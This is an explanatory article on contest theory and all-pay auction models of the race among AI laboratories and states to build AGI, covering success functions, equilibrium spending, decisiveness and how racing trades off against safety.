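# Contest theory and all-pay auction models of the race to AGI

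## What a contest is and why the AGI race is modelled as one

Contest theory is the branch of game theory that studies competitions in which all competitors spend money or effort but only some win anything. Economists developed it from the late 1960s onwards to explain lobbying, lawsuits, patent races and wars. Since the mid-2010s, a small group of researchers has applied it to the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Companies and governments are spending very large sums to reach AGI, each partly because the others are, and the worry is that they will cut corners on safety to get there sooner. Contest theory offers a way to work out how hard they will compete and what would make them compete less hard.

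### The parts of a contest

The textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* defines a contest as any situation in which several agents compete for one or more prizes through costly actions. For example, parties campaign for office, litigants hire lawyers to win an inheritance, and firms pay for research to win a patent. Economists call the costly action "effort", even when it only involves spending money.

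These situations share three features. Effort is sunk, so a litigant who loses still pays the lawyers. Each contestant's effort lowers the others' chances of winning. The prize goes to only one contestant or a few, however hard the rest have worked. An ordinary auction lacks the first feature because losing bidders keep their money, and piecework lacks the second because one worker's output doesn't reduce another's pay.

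A contestant *i* who puts in effort *x*ᵢ and wins a prize worth *V* with probability *p*ᵢ expects a payoff of *p*ᵢ*V* − *x*ᵢ. The contest success function is the formula that turns all the contestants' efforts into their probabilities of winning. *The theory of contests* (Corchón, 2007) lists the same elements and adds a cost function for each contestant, because the same effort may cost one contestant more than another.

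A contestant's *best response* is the effort that maximises its expected payoff given its rivals' efforts. In an example from Corchón, two political parties advertise for votes, and each party's chance of winning office equals its share of total advertising. Suppose office is worth 100 to both. If one party spends 16, the other does best to spend 24. This gives it a 60% chance of winning, worth 60 on average, which leaves 36 after subtracting the 24 it spent. Spending either 16 or 34 would leave it with 34 on average.

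Once the second party spends 24, the first would rather spend about 25 than 16. The adjusting stops only when both spend 25, where neither can gain by changing its own effort alone. This is a *Nash equilibrium* (equilibrium for short), and each party expects to clear 25 there. Both would be better off spending 5 and clearing 45, but they cannot stay at 5, because either one could then spend 17 and expect to clear about 60. Much of the writing on AI races elaborates on this incentive to outspend a rival who holds back.

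Some contests have no equilibrium in fixed efforts. Suppose the prize is worth 3, each of two contestants can spend 0, 1 or 2, the higher spender takes the prize, and a tie splits it. The best response to 0 is 1, the best response to 1 is 2, and the best response to 2 is 0, so for any pair of efforts, at least one contestant would gain by changing. The equilibrium is in *mixed strategies*, where each contestant chooses at random with definite probabilities, in this case one third for each effort. Against a rival who does that, all three efforts bring the same expected payoff of one half, so neither contestant can gain by choosing differently. The contestants need not actually randomise, since the probabilities can also represent how unsure each side is about the other.

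### Where the theory comes from

Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that economists were underestimating the cost of monopoly, because firms spend much of the profit competing for it. *An Introduction to Contests* gives the example of Alexander Graham Bell, who faced 600 lawsuits in securing the telephone patent. In a 1974 paper on trade policy, Anne Krueger called this kind of competition rent-seeking. Tullock's 1980 paper on rent-seeking supplied the contest success function, which gave economists a single framework for analysing lobbying, litigation and war.

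Economists studying innovation separately developed similar models. Glenn Loury in 1979, and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz in 1980, modelled firms racing for a discovery. As Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin*, each firm in these early models makes a single investment choice, and the models relate market structure to the speed of research. In 2003, Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe connected the two lines of research in a paper, listed in Corchón's bibliography, on the strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation and patent-race games. This equivalence lets theorists apply results about lobbyists to AI laboratories.

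In Tullock's formula, the bigger spender usually wins, but chance can change the result. In 1989, Arye Hillman and John Riley analysed political contests in which the biggest spender is certain to win and the losers still pay. Economists call this an all-pay auction. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of an AI race in 2016.

### From the model to the AI race

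To apply contest theory to AGI, an author has to decide who is competing. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, has three leading laboratories in mind. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms and note that the players might also be nation states. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) treat the contestants as two countries, such as the United States and China, whose governments steer their companies. The choice affects what losing means, because a laboratory that comes second loses customers, while a country may lose military standing as well.

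The prize is what a contestant gains by winning rather than losing. At one extreme, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the AGI race as close to winner-takes-all. In Gan's less extreme model, every laboratory keeps a stake if no catastrophe occurs, and one of them also wins a commercial prize. The prize makes up half of the industry's final value in Gan's baseline, so with three laboratories the winner ends up with four times what a loser has. Abraham and colleagues also give the second country a payoff, which comes from adopting the AGI that the first has built.

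The papers are hardest to compare on effort, because the word has two meanings. One is money or what it buys, such as chips, electricity and researchers. The other is safety given up for speed. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) uses only the second meaning. A developer in that model chooses how much restraint to drop, for instance how much it lets an AI system do independently. Dropping restraint costs no money and makes the technology stronger, but beyond a threshold that nobody knows in advance, it brings disaster on every player.

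When effort takes the form of money, a contestant loses what it spends whether or not it wins, so spending 10 less saves it 10. When effort takes the form of reduced safety, it does harm only if something goes wrong, but the harm then falls on everyone, including people who never entered the race. A contestant also doesn't always benefit from its own caution. In Polborn's model, the most reckless developer sets the risk for all, so one that is more careful than its rivals gives up some chance of winning without becoming any safer.

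Other authors mix the two. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, give each firm a limited pool of resources to divide between speed and safety. Gan holds the safety share of computing power fixed and lets laboratories choose how much of the rest goes into capability research. In Gan's model, speed is dangerous mainly because it leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up before more powerful systems arrive. The chips could be serving customers instead, but the laboratories' payoffs exclude that revenue, so research costs them no money and it is the fear of catastrophe that holds them back. Abraham and colleagues let each country choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk, and both countries bear a shared cost if either accelerates.

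A theorem about laboratories' spending therefore does not establish whether a rule that reduced spending would make them safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more or less dangerous once it arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical threshold. With few firms, extra resources can leave room for more safety work alongside capability work, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

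### What has to be true for the model to fit

First place has to be worth much more than second. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, this gap matters much more than the total value of AGI. In a made-up example, first place is worth 100 and second place 40, and a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent. Accelerating gains it 20 percent of the gap of 60, which is 12. If a rushed AGI does each country 10 in expected harm, both accelerate whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had. If second place is worth 60 instead, AGI is more valuable overall, but the gain from accelerating falls to 8, which is less than the harm. Mutual restraint then becomes an equilibrium, but mutual acceleration remains one too, so the countries still have to trust each other to choose the better one.

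A contest model also assumes that contestants cannot recover what they spend, which is only partly true of the AGI race. Gan points out that research and serving customers use the same chips, and a data centre that fails to produce the first AGI can still earn money by running ordinary models. Only the spending that a loser cannot get back is sunk, such as researchers' salaries or the cost of a training run that a rival's model made worthless. Abraham and colleagues allow for this in a second version of their model, where both countries collect returns from incremental progress in every round before AGI appears. The larger these returns are, the more the spending resembles ordinary investment, which a laboratory might make even without a rival.

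Finally, the rivals have to be responding to one another, and there is some testimony that they are. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," Hassabis replied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. This is suggestive at best, since executives have reasons to blame competitors for a pace their companies might have chosen anyway. Fudenberg and Koh's own analysis allows for that possibility, because it finds that a firm carries on whether or not its rival stops when the risk is low compared with the profit from further development.

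Even authors who take it for granted that rivals respond to one firm's restraint disagree about how they respond. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint by one laboratory can make the others slow down, speed up or do nothing, depending on the size of the prize relative to the stake that everyone keeps.

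### The objection that there is no single winner

Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country develops AGI, and they call its arrival a one-time event. Many people doubt this. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that AGI does not mark a sudden change in AI systems' capabilities or effects, and that if a company announced it had built AGI, nothing would change for businesses or policymakers. The Berkman Klein Center's summary (2025) says that the effects that matter will come from long-term diffusion.

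In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that national competition in AI consists of five related races rather than a sprint. These include the adoption of AI across the economy and its military use. Jackson grants that there may be a threshold with very large benefits, but argues that reaching AGI first only starts a stream of benefits, which accidents and misuse then reduce. A country that arrives later but handles these problems better could overtake the leader.

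The usual reply is that contest models do not need a single winner. *An Introduction to Contests* interprets *p*ᵢ as either the probability of winning an indivisible prize or a contestant's share of a divisible one. To a contestant who cares only about expected payoff, a 60 percent chance of 100 is worth the same as a certain 60, so the same mathematics covers both readings. The chapter notes exceptions, chiefly in contests that run over time and can bankrupt a player. Polborn also offers both readings. In Fudenberg and Koh's leading example, the firms collect shares of a continuing flow of profit, which fits Jackson's stream of benefits fairly well. In *Tournaments with a Standard*, Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024) treat winner-take-all and equal sharing as the two ends of a range of prize schemes.

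Dividing the prize into shares deals with the objection to a single winner better than the objection to a single finish line. A share that depends on effort before AGI still rewards racing, whereas Jackson's latecomer gets ahead through what it does afterwards. A contest model can represent that too if its *decisiveness* is low, meaning that putting in more effort than a rival does little to increase one's share of the prize. The objection then becomes a quantitative claim that the gap between first and second is small, or that effort before the finish line does little to decide who gets what. That may well be right, but the models do not settle it. Gan, for instance, has no measurement of how much a head start is worth, and instead picks the value at which three racing laboratories would put half their computing power into research.

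Contestants, however, act on what they believe the prize is worth. According to UChicago News, the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assumes that firms *believe* there is enormous value in being first. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right but the laboratories disagree with them, the laboratories will still race, even though the prize is smaller than they think.

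## How research spending turns into a chance of winning

Economists mostly use Tullock's contest success function. Under it, contestant *i* wins with probability

*p*ᵢ = *x*ᵢʳ / (*x*₁ʳ + *x*₂ʳ + … + *x*ₙʳ),

where *x*ᵢ is its own effort and *n* is the number of contestants. If nobody spends anything, they all have the same chance. The exponent *r* sets how decisive the contest is. When *r* is 1, the contest works like a lottery in which every dollar buys one ticket, as in the advertising example above. A contestant that spends twice as much as its only rival wins 59 percent of the time if *r* is 0.5, 67 percent if *r* is 1, 80 percent if *r* is 2 and 97 percent if *r* is 5. At *r* = 0 spending makes no difference, and as *r* grows without limit the contest becomes an all-pay auction.

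### The equilibrium between identical contestants

To find how much identical contestants spend, hold all but one of them fixed and write *S* for the sum of the others' *x*ʳ. The remaining contestant expects a payoff of *Vx*ʳ/(*x*ʳ + *S*) − *x*. It does best where one more dollar of spending adds exactly one dollar of expected prize, which means

*rVx*ʳ⁻¹*S* / (*x*ʳ + *S*)² = 1.

Since the contestants are identical, look for an equilibrium in which they all spend the same *x*. Then *S* is (*n* − 1)*x*ʳ and the bracket is *nx*ʳ. Most of the powers of *x* cancel, which leaves *r*(*n* − 1)*V*/(*n*²*x*) = 1, so each contestant spends

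*x* = *r*(*n* − 1)*V*/*n*².

With two contestants, *r* = 1 and a prize of 100, this gives spending of 25 each, as in the advertising example. If *r* is 2, each spends 50 for an even chance of winning 100, and so makes no profit on average.

The formula holds only up to that second case. Multiplying both sides of the condition for the best effort by *x* gives *x* = *rp*(1 − *p*)*V*, where *p* is the contestant's chance of winning. A contestant can always stay out and lose nothing, so it will never spend more than its expected winnings, *pV*. Together these require *p* to be at least 1 − 1/*r*. When everyone has the same chance, 1/*n*, *r* can be at most *n*/(*n* − 1). This limit is 2 for two contestants, 1.5 for three and about 1.1 for ten. Corchón proves that for *r* up to 1 there is no other equilibrium in fixed efforts.

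Suppose two contestants compete for a prize of 100 and *r* is 3. Under the formula, each would spend 75 for an even chance of winning, so each would lose 25 on average and would rather quit. But if one quits, the other can cut its spending to almost nothing and still win, which gives the first a reason to return, so no pair of fixed efforts is stable. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) proves that the same holds for any number of contestants, even with different exponents, as long as every exponent is above 2. Each active contestant would then need a better than even chance of winning, which two contestants cannot both have.

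With three or more contestants, some can stay out in equilibrium. If there are three contestants for a prize worth 100 and *r* is 1.8, then in one equilibrium two spend 45 each and the third spends nothing, because it would lose money on average whatever amount it spent.

When *r* is above 2 but finite, contestants have to randomise how much they spend. *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests* (Ewerhart, 2015) shows that in any symmetric equilibrium of this kind, they choose from infinitely many separate amounts, which cluster only near zero. The familiar result that spending rises in proportion to *r* therefore holds only in fairly indecisive contests, where *r* is 2 or less. Applying it to a close race between two AI laboratories means assuming that a laboratory with twice its rival's budget would still lose at least one time in five.

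### When only the gap counts

In Tullock's formula, spending 2 against 1 gives the same chance as spending 200 against 100. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which the chance depends on the difference between the efforts. The first of two contestants then wins with probability

*p*₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(*k*(*x*₂ − *x*₁))),

where *k* plays the part of *r*. This is a logistic curve, and it is steepest where the two efforts are equal. Hirshleifer thought that this suited warfare, where an army gains most by going from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger.

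The two forms can give the bigger spender very different chances:

| Efforts | Ratio form, *r* = 1 | Difference form, *k* = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 67% | 51% |
| 20 against 0 | 100% | 69% |
| 120 against 100 | 55% | 69% |
| 200 against 100 | 67% | 98% |

Hirshleifer's main objection to the ratio form was that it rules out peace. If neither side spends anything, the smallest expenditure raises a contestant's chance of winning from 50 to 100 percent, so one side always starts spending. In the difference form, the first unit of effort adds only *kV*/4 to the expected prize. With *k* at 0.04 and a prize *V* of 100, this equals 1, the cost of the unit, so neither side gains by starting and each keeps an expected 50. With a larger prize, peace is no longer an equilibrium, and evenly matched contestants randomise their effort.

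One side can also choose to spend nothing. In another of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one contestant and 100 to the other. The first spends about 66, and the second spends nothing but still has a 7 percent chance of winning.

Whether rivals can hold back without an agreement depends partly on the modeller's choice between the ratio and difference forms. Neither form is convincing when effort is near zero. Under the ratio form, a laboratory with one graphics card would be certain to build AGI if all the others stopped. Under the difference form, a laboratory that does no research might still build it first. That makes little sense for an invention, though the difference form could describe a share of the profits, since a company can sell products based on methods others discovered. Gan avoids the problem by applying the difference form to arrival dates instead of spending,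 so each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds by the same factor.

### What the axioms settle

Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, worked out which general properties of a contest lead to which formula for the chance of winning. Some of these properties are hard to dispute, such as that more effort raises a contestant's own chance and lowers the others', that any positive effort gives some chance, and that two contestants who swap efforts also swap chances. A more contentious property is that the odds between two contestants do not change when a third enters or leaves. If all of these hold, each contestant's chance equals its score divided by the sum of all scores, where the score is some increasing function of effort.

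One further property determines the form of that function. The result is Tullock's formula if multiplying everyone's effort by the same number leaves the chances unchanged, and Hirshleifer's if adding the same amount to everyone's effort leaves them unchanged.

Suppose one laboratory spends $10 billion and its rival $5 billion, and then both double their budgets. The odds stay the same in the ratio form. In the difference form, doubling the gap squares the leader's odds, so 2 to 1 becomes 4 to 1. If both instead add $10 billion to their original budgets, the odds stay the same in the difference form, while in the ratio form with *r* = 1 the leader's odds fall from 2 to 1 to 4 to 3. For money, the ratio form seems more natural, since a gap of $5 billion surely matters less once everyone is spending $100 billion. Corchón also objects that the chances in difference forms depend on whether one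 measures effort in dollars or cents, although rescaling *k* fixes that.

The property about third contestants can fail. In Corchón's example of a three-team league, Team 1 reliably outscores Team 2 in their matches against each other, and Team 2 always beats Team 3, but half the time Team 1 loses both its matches against Team 3. Team 1 therefore wins the league only half the time, though it would always win if Team 3 withdrew. Something similar could happen in AI if a laboratory giving away its models took customers mainly from one of two larger rivals. Even where every axiom holds, *r* could be any positive number.

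### Formulas from random discovery

Some economists have derived the same formulas from models of how inventions happen, and these derivations give *r* a meaning. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) reviews several of them.

The simplest model comes from Richard Fullerton and Preston McAfee's work on research tournaments, which Baye and Hoppe extended. Each unit of spending pays for one experiment, each experiment yields an idea of random quality, and the best idea wins. If one firm runs 60 experiments and another runs 40, each of the 100 is equally likely to produce the best idea, so the first firm has a 60 percent chance of winning. A firm's chance of winning therefore equals its share of total spending, which is Tullock's formula with *r* = 1.

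In Loury's patent race, the first firm to make a discovery wins, rather than the one with the best idea. A firm's spending, *x*, sets its rate of discovery, which is its chance of success per unit of time. Its chance of being first is its rate divided by the sum of everyone's rates. If the rate is proportional to *x*ʳ, this gives Tullock's formula again. The exponent *r* measures returns to research, so an *r* of 0.5 means a firm must quadruple its spending to double its rate of discovery. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of capability progress. If the same held for Loury's rate of discovery, *r* would be 0.5.

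Baye and Hoppe's equivalence between these two models and a Tullock contest holds only under certain conditions. In the tournament, firms can only run whole numbers of experiments, and the value of the best idea normally grows with the total number of experiments, so the model needs a further adjustment to keep the prize fixed. In the patent race, *r* must be at most 1, the prize can't be too large, and the equivalence holds only as the discount rate approaches zero. A firm that discounts the future also gains from an earlier discovery, regardless of its rivals.

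Another derivation treats each contestant's performance as its effort multiplied by luck. If luck follows a particular distribution, the chance of performing best is given by Tullock's formula, and *r* is higher when luck varies less. Drugov and colleagues use this connection to apply results about noisy tournaments to the models of Tullock, Loury, and Fullerton and McAfee.

These derivations make a low *r* look reasonable for research that depends on a lucky idea, but they may not describe the AGI race. In Loury's model, a firm that has searched for five years without success is no closer to it than when it started. An AI laboratory that has spent five years building data centres and training models presumably is closer. If progress depends predictably on compute, luck matters less and *r* could be well above 1.

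### Why decisive races are usually more dangerous

Decisiveness matters for safety as well as for spending. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a dangerous military technology such as advanced AI. Each state has a fixed research capability and chooses a level of safety, *q*, the probability that its technology will work without a disaster if it wins. A disaster leaves both states with nothing. Each unit of safety lowers the state's performance by one unit, and the gap in performance determines each state's chance of winning through a logistic function with decisiveness *m*.

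In the simplest case, the two states are equally capable, know it, and consider losing as bad as a disaster. If both choose the same *q*, each wins half the time. Lowering *q* by 0.01 then reduces a state's expected payoff by 0.005 of the prize, because it wins half the time and its technology is slightly more likely to fail. It also raises the state's chance of winning by 0.01 × *m*/4, and a win is worth *q* of the prize on average. The loss and the gain balance when *q* = 2/*m*. When *m* is 2 or less, both states choose full safety. They accept a 50 percent risk of disaster when *m* is 4, and an 80 percent risk when it is 10.

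Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that if each state knows only its own capability, or knows neither state's, greater decisiveness (a higher *m*) always raises the risk once it is above zero. If both capabilities are public, they prove only that a perfectly decisive race is riskier than a completely random one. In their simulations of this case, risk rises steeply with *m*, then falls slightly once *m* passes about 20.

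When hostility is high, publishing capabilities lowers the risk in less decisive races but raises it in very decisive ones. In the main simulation, the effect reverses at a decisiveness *m* of about 6. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically.

Their historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk greatly. The United States then spent heavily on the Manhattan Project and went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere. This sequence fits the model, but the United States had also entered the Second World War in December 1941, which would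 have made it hurry anyway.

Effort in this model means safety given up, so *m* measures how much a state gains by giving up safety. That gain might be small even if money is very decisive. In Gan's baseline, a laboratory racing at full speed puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety. Moving all of its safety compute into capability research would give it 10 percent more capability compute than an otherwise equal rival. In a Tullock contest over research compute, its chance of winning would then rise from 50 to only 52 percent with *r* = 1, and to 72 percent with *r* = 10. Safety can also take time, for instance when a laboratory delays a release to run more tests, and that may matter more than the compute.

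### How decisive is spending on AI?

Leads among released models have been short. The best models whose weights anyone can download have trailed the best publicly available closed models by months.

This is some evidence against the view that outspending rivals today secures a lasting technical lead. But the lags don't support the conclusion that the exponent *r* is low, because *r* connects spending to the chance of winning the prize, and a lag in months measures neither. A lead of a few months might be worth almost nothing in the chatbot market but almost everything if the first AGI could quickly improve itself.

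Even if we knew that the leader had a 75 percent chance of beating its only rival, we would need to know how much more it spends to work out *r*. If it spends nine times as much, *r* is 0.5. If it spends three times as much, *r* is 1, and if it spends only 20 percent more, *r* is about 6. Comparable figures for research spending are hard to find. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen quickly, but a follower's research budget could be large even if its finished model is cheap to run.

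A leader's spending also speeds up its followers, who read its published methods and can train their own models on its outputs. Tullock's and Hirshleifer's formulas leave out this effect, since in both a rival's effort can only lower a contestant's chance of winning. Because followers learn from leaders, a short lag between them could mean that research spending achieves little, or that it achieves a lot and the results spread quickly. The comparison also excludes models that closed laboratories have built but not released.

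Economists have struggled to measure decisiveness even in contests with thousands of recorded results. Jia and colleagues point out that researchers rarely observe effort and have to use stand-ins, such as troop numbers in wars. Results also affect effort. In a study of professional basketball, Hao Jia dropped every game in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches then rest their best players. An AI laboratory that falls behind may likewise spend more to catch up, or lose its investors and spend less. The choice of formula is also hard to test, because the main candidates fit most data about equally well.

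One also cannot infer the decisiveness parameter *r* from the laboratories' spending alone. In the symmetric equilibrium, two contestants who each spend 25 could be competing for a prize of 100 with *r* = 1 or for a prize of 50 with *r* = 2. Gan has the same problem, because the pace of racing determines only the product of decisiveness and the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan's fitted value for decisiveness, at which a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds by 2.5, therefore depends on an assumed prize.

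The standard remedy is to find something that changes one contestant's effort for reasons unrelated to its chance of winning. Economists studying civil wars have used rainfall this way. The closest equivalent in AI is export controls that cut a laboratory's supply of chips, but governments tighten these controls partly because the laboratories they target are doing well.

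## The all-pay auction, in which the highest spender wins for certain

In an all-pay auction, the limiting case of Tullock's contest, a player who outspends every rival by even a dollar wins the whole prize. "Bid" here means the same as "effort".

Such a contest has no equilibrium in fixed bids. Suppose laboratories A and B compete for a prize of 100, with A bidding 40 and B bidding 30. B is paying 30 for nothing, so it would rather drop out or bid 41. If B drops out, A is wasting most of its 40, because a bid of 1 would win. If B bids 41, A does better at 42, and the bids climb until winning would cost more than the prize is worth. Then one of them quits and the other cuts its bid back to 1. Equal bids are also unstable, because one extra dollar turns an even chance into a certain win. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, give the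 same argument for any number of contestants.

### The equilibrium between two contestants

The contestants therefore have to be unpredictable. Write *F*(*x*) for the probability that the rival bids no more than *x*. A bid of *x* then earns, on average,

*V* × *F*(*x*) − *x*.

As in the earlier example of a mixed strategy, every bid that a contestant uses must earn the same on average. If the contestants are equal, that amount is zero. They cannot both have a positive probability of bidding exactly zero, because either could then gain by bidding a cent instead. The lowest bids therefore almost never win and earn about zero, so the other bids must also earn zero. Setting the expression to zero gives *F*(*x*) = *x*/*V*, so each contestant's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *V*.

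With a prize of 100, a bid of 30 wins 30 percent of the time, so it earns 30 on average and costs 30. A bid of 70 also breaks even. Each of the two contestants bids 50 on average, wins half the time and has an expected profit of zero, whereas in a Tullock contest with *r* = 1 each would have an expected profit of 25.

Now let the prize be worth *v*₁ = 100 to the stronger contestant and *v*₂ = 80 to the weaker. The weaker will never bid more than 80, so the stronger can guarantee itself 20 by bidding slightly more than that. One contestant's lowest bids must still earn nothing, and since the stronger can always get 20, the weaker must have an expected payoff of zero. The highest bid either uses must be 80. If it were lower, the weaker could bid slightly more, win for certain and make a profit. A bid of 80 gives the stronger exactly 20, so every other bid it uses must earn 20 too.

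These payoffs determine both mixed strategies. With *G*₁ for the distribution of the stronger's bids and *G*₂ for the weaker's,

*v*₂*G*₁(*x*) − *x* = 0, so *G*₁(*x*) = *x*/*v*₂;

*v*₁*G*₂(*x*) − *x* = *v*₁ − *v*₂, so *G*₂(*x*) = (*v*₁ − *v*₂ + *x*)/*v*₁.

The stronger bidder draws its bid uniformly at random between 0 and 80. The weaker bidder stays out with probability 1 − *v*₂/*v*₁, here 20 percent, and otherwise draws its bid the same way. When both bid, each wins half the time, and the stronger also wins whenever the weaker stays out.

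| | Stronger | Weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the prize | 100 | 80 |
| Chance of staying out | 0% | 20% |
| Average bid | 40 | 32 |
| Chance of winning | 60% | 40% |
| Average winnings | 60 | 32 |
| Expected payoff | 20 | 0 |

The average bids are *v*₂/2 and *v*₂²/(2*v*₁), which add up to *v*₂(*v*₁ + *v*₂)/(2*v*₁), or 72 in this case. In *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, Hillman and Riley (1989) used unequal valuations to explain why few lobbyists are active and why they spend little relative to the stakes.

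Each contestant's bids depend on what the prize is worth to the other. If *v*₁, the prize's value to the stronger contestant, rises to 200, that contestant still bids 40 on average, but the weaker one stays out 60 percent of the time and bids only 16 on average, counting those times as zero.

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) point out in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that a difference in valuation can also represent a difference in ability. Suppose both laboratories value the prize at 100, but the weaker laboratory pays 1.25 for computing power that costs the stronger one 1. The weaker laboratory then behaves as if the prize were worth 80 units of computing power. The table still gives the right bids in units of computing power, but in money the weaker laboratory spends 40 on average, and the two together spend 80 rather than 72.

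### More than two contestants

With *n* equal contestants, a bid wins only if it beats all *n* − 1 others, so *F*(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ has to equal *x*/*V*. Hillman and Samet show that each contestant then bids *V*/*n* on average and still has an expected profit of zero. As *n* grows, most bids become very small. With a prize of 100, half of all bids fall below 50 when there are two contestants, below 25 when there are three and below 0.2 when there are ten. The average among ten is still 10, because a few bids are very large.

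Hillman and Samet believed that in the only other equilibria, some contestants stay out for good. Baye and colleagues found infinitely many in between. For example, with three contestants and a prize of 100, one may stay out half the time and otherwise bid at least 25. The other two then spread half their bids evenly between 0 and 25, so the first would lose on average by entering with a bid below 25. Any other cut-off between 0 and 100 also gives an equilibrium. When contestants are equal, the choice of equilibrium makes little difference, since each contestant's average net gain is zero and total spending averages 100 in all of them.

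It matters slightly more when one strong contestant faces several equal, weaker ones. In that case, Baye and colleagues show, average total spending is

(*v*₂/*v*₁) × *v*₂ + (1 − *v*₂/*v*₁) × (the stronger's average bid).

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to one contestant and 80 to each of two others. If one of the two weaker contestants always stays out, expected total spending is 72, as before. If both weaker contestants use the same strategy, the stronger one bids about 32 on average instead of 40, and expected total spending falls to about 70. In both cases, the stronger contestant's expected gain after spending is 20, and the others' is zero.

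If the third contestant values the prize at only 70, it stays out. A bid of 40, for instance, would beat both rivals 30 percent of the time, so its expected winnings would be 21, less than the bid. When all the valuations differ, only the two contestants with the highest valuations bid.

The model predicts that only the top two contestants will spend anything unless others tie for second, which fits the AI race badly. Gan notes that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which all signed the White House's accord on AI safety controls in September 2026, all develop large models. It is very unlikely that all the firms behind the leader are tied for second.

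### Different costs and head starts

Siegel (2008), in *All-Pay Contests*, showed how to calculate the payoffs when contestants differ in their costs as well as in how much they value the prize. Each contestant chooses a score, such as the quality of its AI system, and has its own cost of achieving each score. The highest score wins. A contestant's *reach* is the highest score it could produce without losing money if it were sure to win. With one prize, the *threshold* is the second-highest reach, and a contestant's *power* is its payoff from winning for certain with a score equal to the threshold.

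Siegel proves that each contestant's expected payoff is its power, or zero if its power is negative. In the example above, the reaches are 100 and 80, so the threshold is 80 and the powers are 20 and 0. The theorem requires that no other contestant has the same reach as the second-ranked one, and that the second-ranked contestant's costs are still rising as it approaches the threshold. Identical contestants violate the first condition, but their expected payoffs are still zero.

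The method makes it easy to value a head start. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to both laboratories and each point of score costs 1, but the leader starts with 30 points. The leader's reach is then 130 and the follower's is 100. The leader can get to the threshold of 100 by spending 70, so its expected payoff is 30, while the follower's is zero.

In equilibrium, the follower stays out 30 percent of the time but spends 45.5 on average, while the leader spends only 24.5. The follower has to spend more because its first 30 only makes up the leader's head start. If the head start is 100 points or more, the follower cannot catch up at a profit, so neither spends anything and the leader wins.

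Siegel's model also allows a third contestant to take part. In one example, three firms lobby for a monopoly, and the third can achieve low scores cheaply but pays more than the others for high ones. All three spend money, although only the first expects a profit. A company with plenty of spare computing power but few leading researchers might stay in the AI race for a similar reason.

Siegel's model also addresses the complaint that AI spending is only partly sunk. Suppose two equal laboratories compete for a prize of 100 and the loser can recover half its money, perhaps by renting out its data centre. Each laboratory still has an expected profit of zero, because both bid more than they would if the loser recovered nothing. The median bid rises from 50 to about 67.

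A minimum cost of entry can keep laboratories out of the race. In Hillman and Samet's model, if a serious attempt at AGI costs at least 40, each of two equal laboratories stays out 40 percent of the time. In 16 percent of cases neither enters and nobody wins the prize.

### What randomising means for a laboratory

A small difference that a rival can't see is enough to make a laboratory's bid look random, even though laboratories presumably don't set their budgets at random.

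Suppose two laboratories each know what the prize is worth to them, but know only that their rival's value is equally likely to be anything from 95 to 105. In equilibrium, a laboratory with value *v* bids (*v*² − 95²)/20, which is 0 if it values the prize at 95, about 49 at 100 and 100 at 105. Neither laboratory randomises, but the bids are spread almost evenly between 0 and 100. Baye and colleagues note that many models with uncertainty or private information similarly approach the all-pay auction as the uncertainty shrinks.

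The prediction that equal rivals make no profit depends on each knowing the other's valuation almost exactly. If valuations were private and could lie anywhere between 0 and 100, a laboratory that valued the prize at 100 would bid only 50 and make a profit of 50. Amann and Leininger (1996), who study all-pay auctions with private information, call the assumption that everyone knows everything "a serious informational restriction".

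It also depends on neither side seeing the other's bid in time to respond. If A's plan to spend 60 leaked, B could win by spending 61 and make a profit of 39. Data centres are hard to hide, but outsiders may not know how much of their computing power goes to research rather than to serving customers. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy about when a firm stops can also endanger both sides. When a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, the two can carry a risky technology further than they would if each saw the other stop at once.

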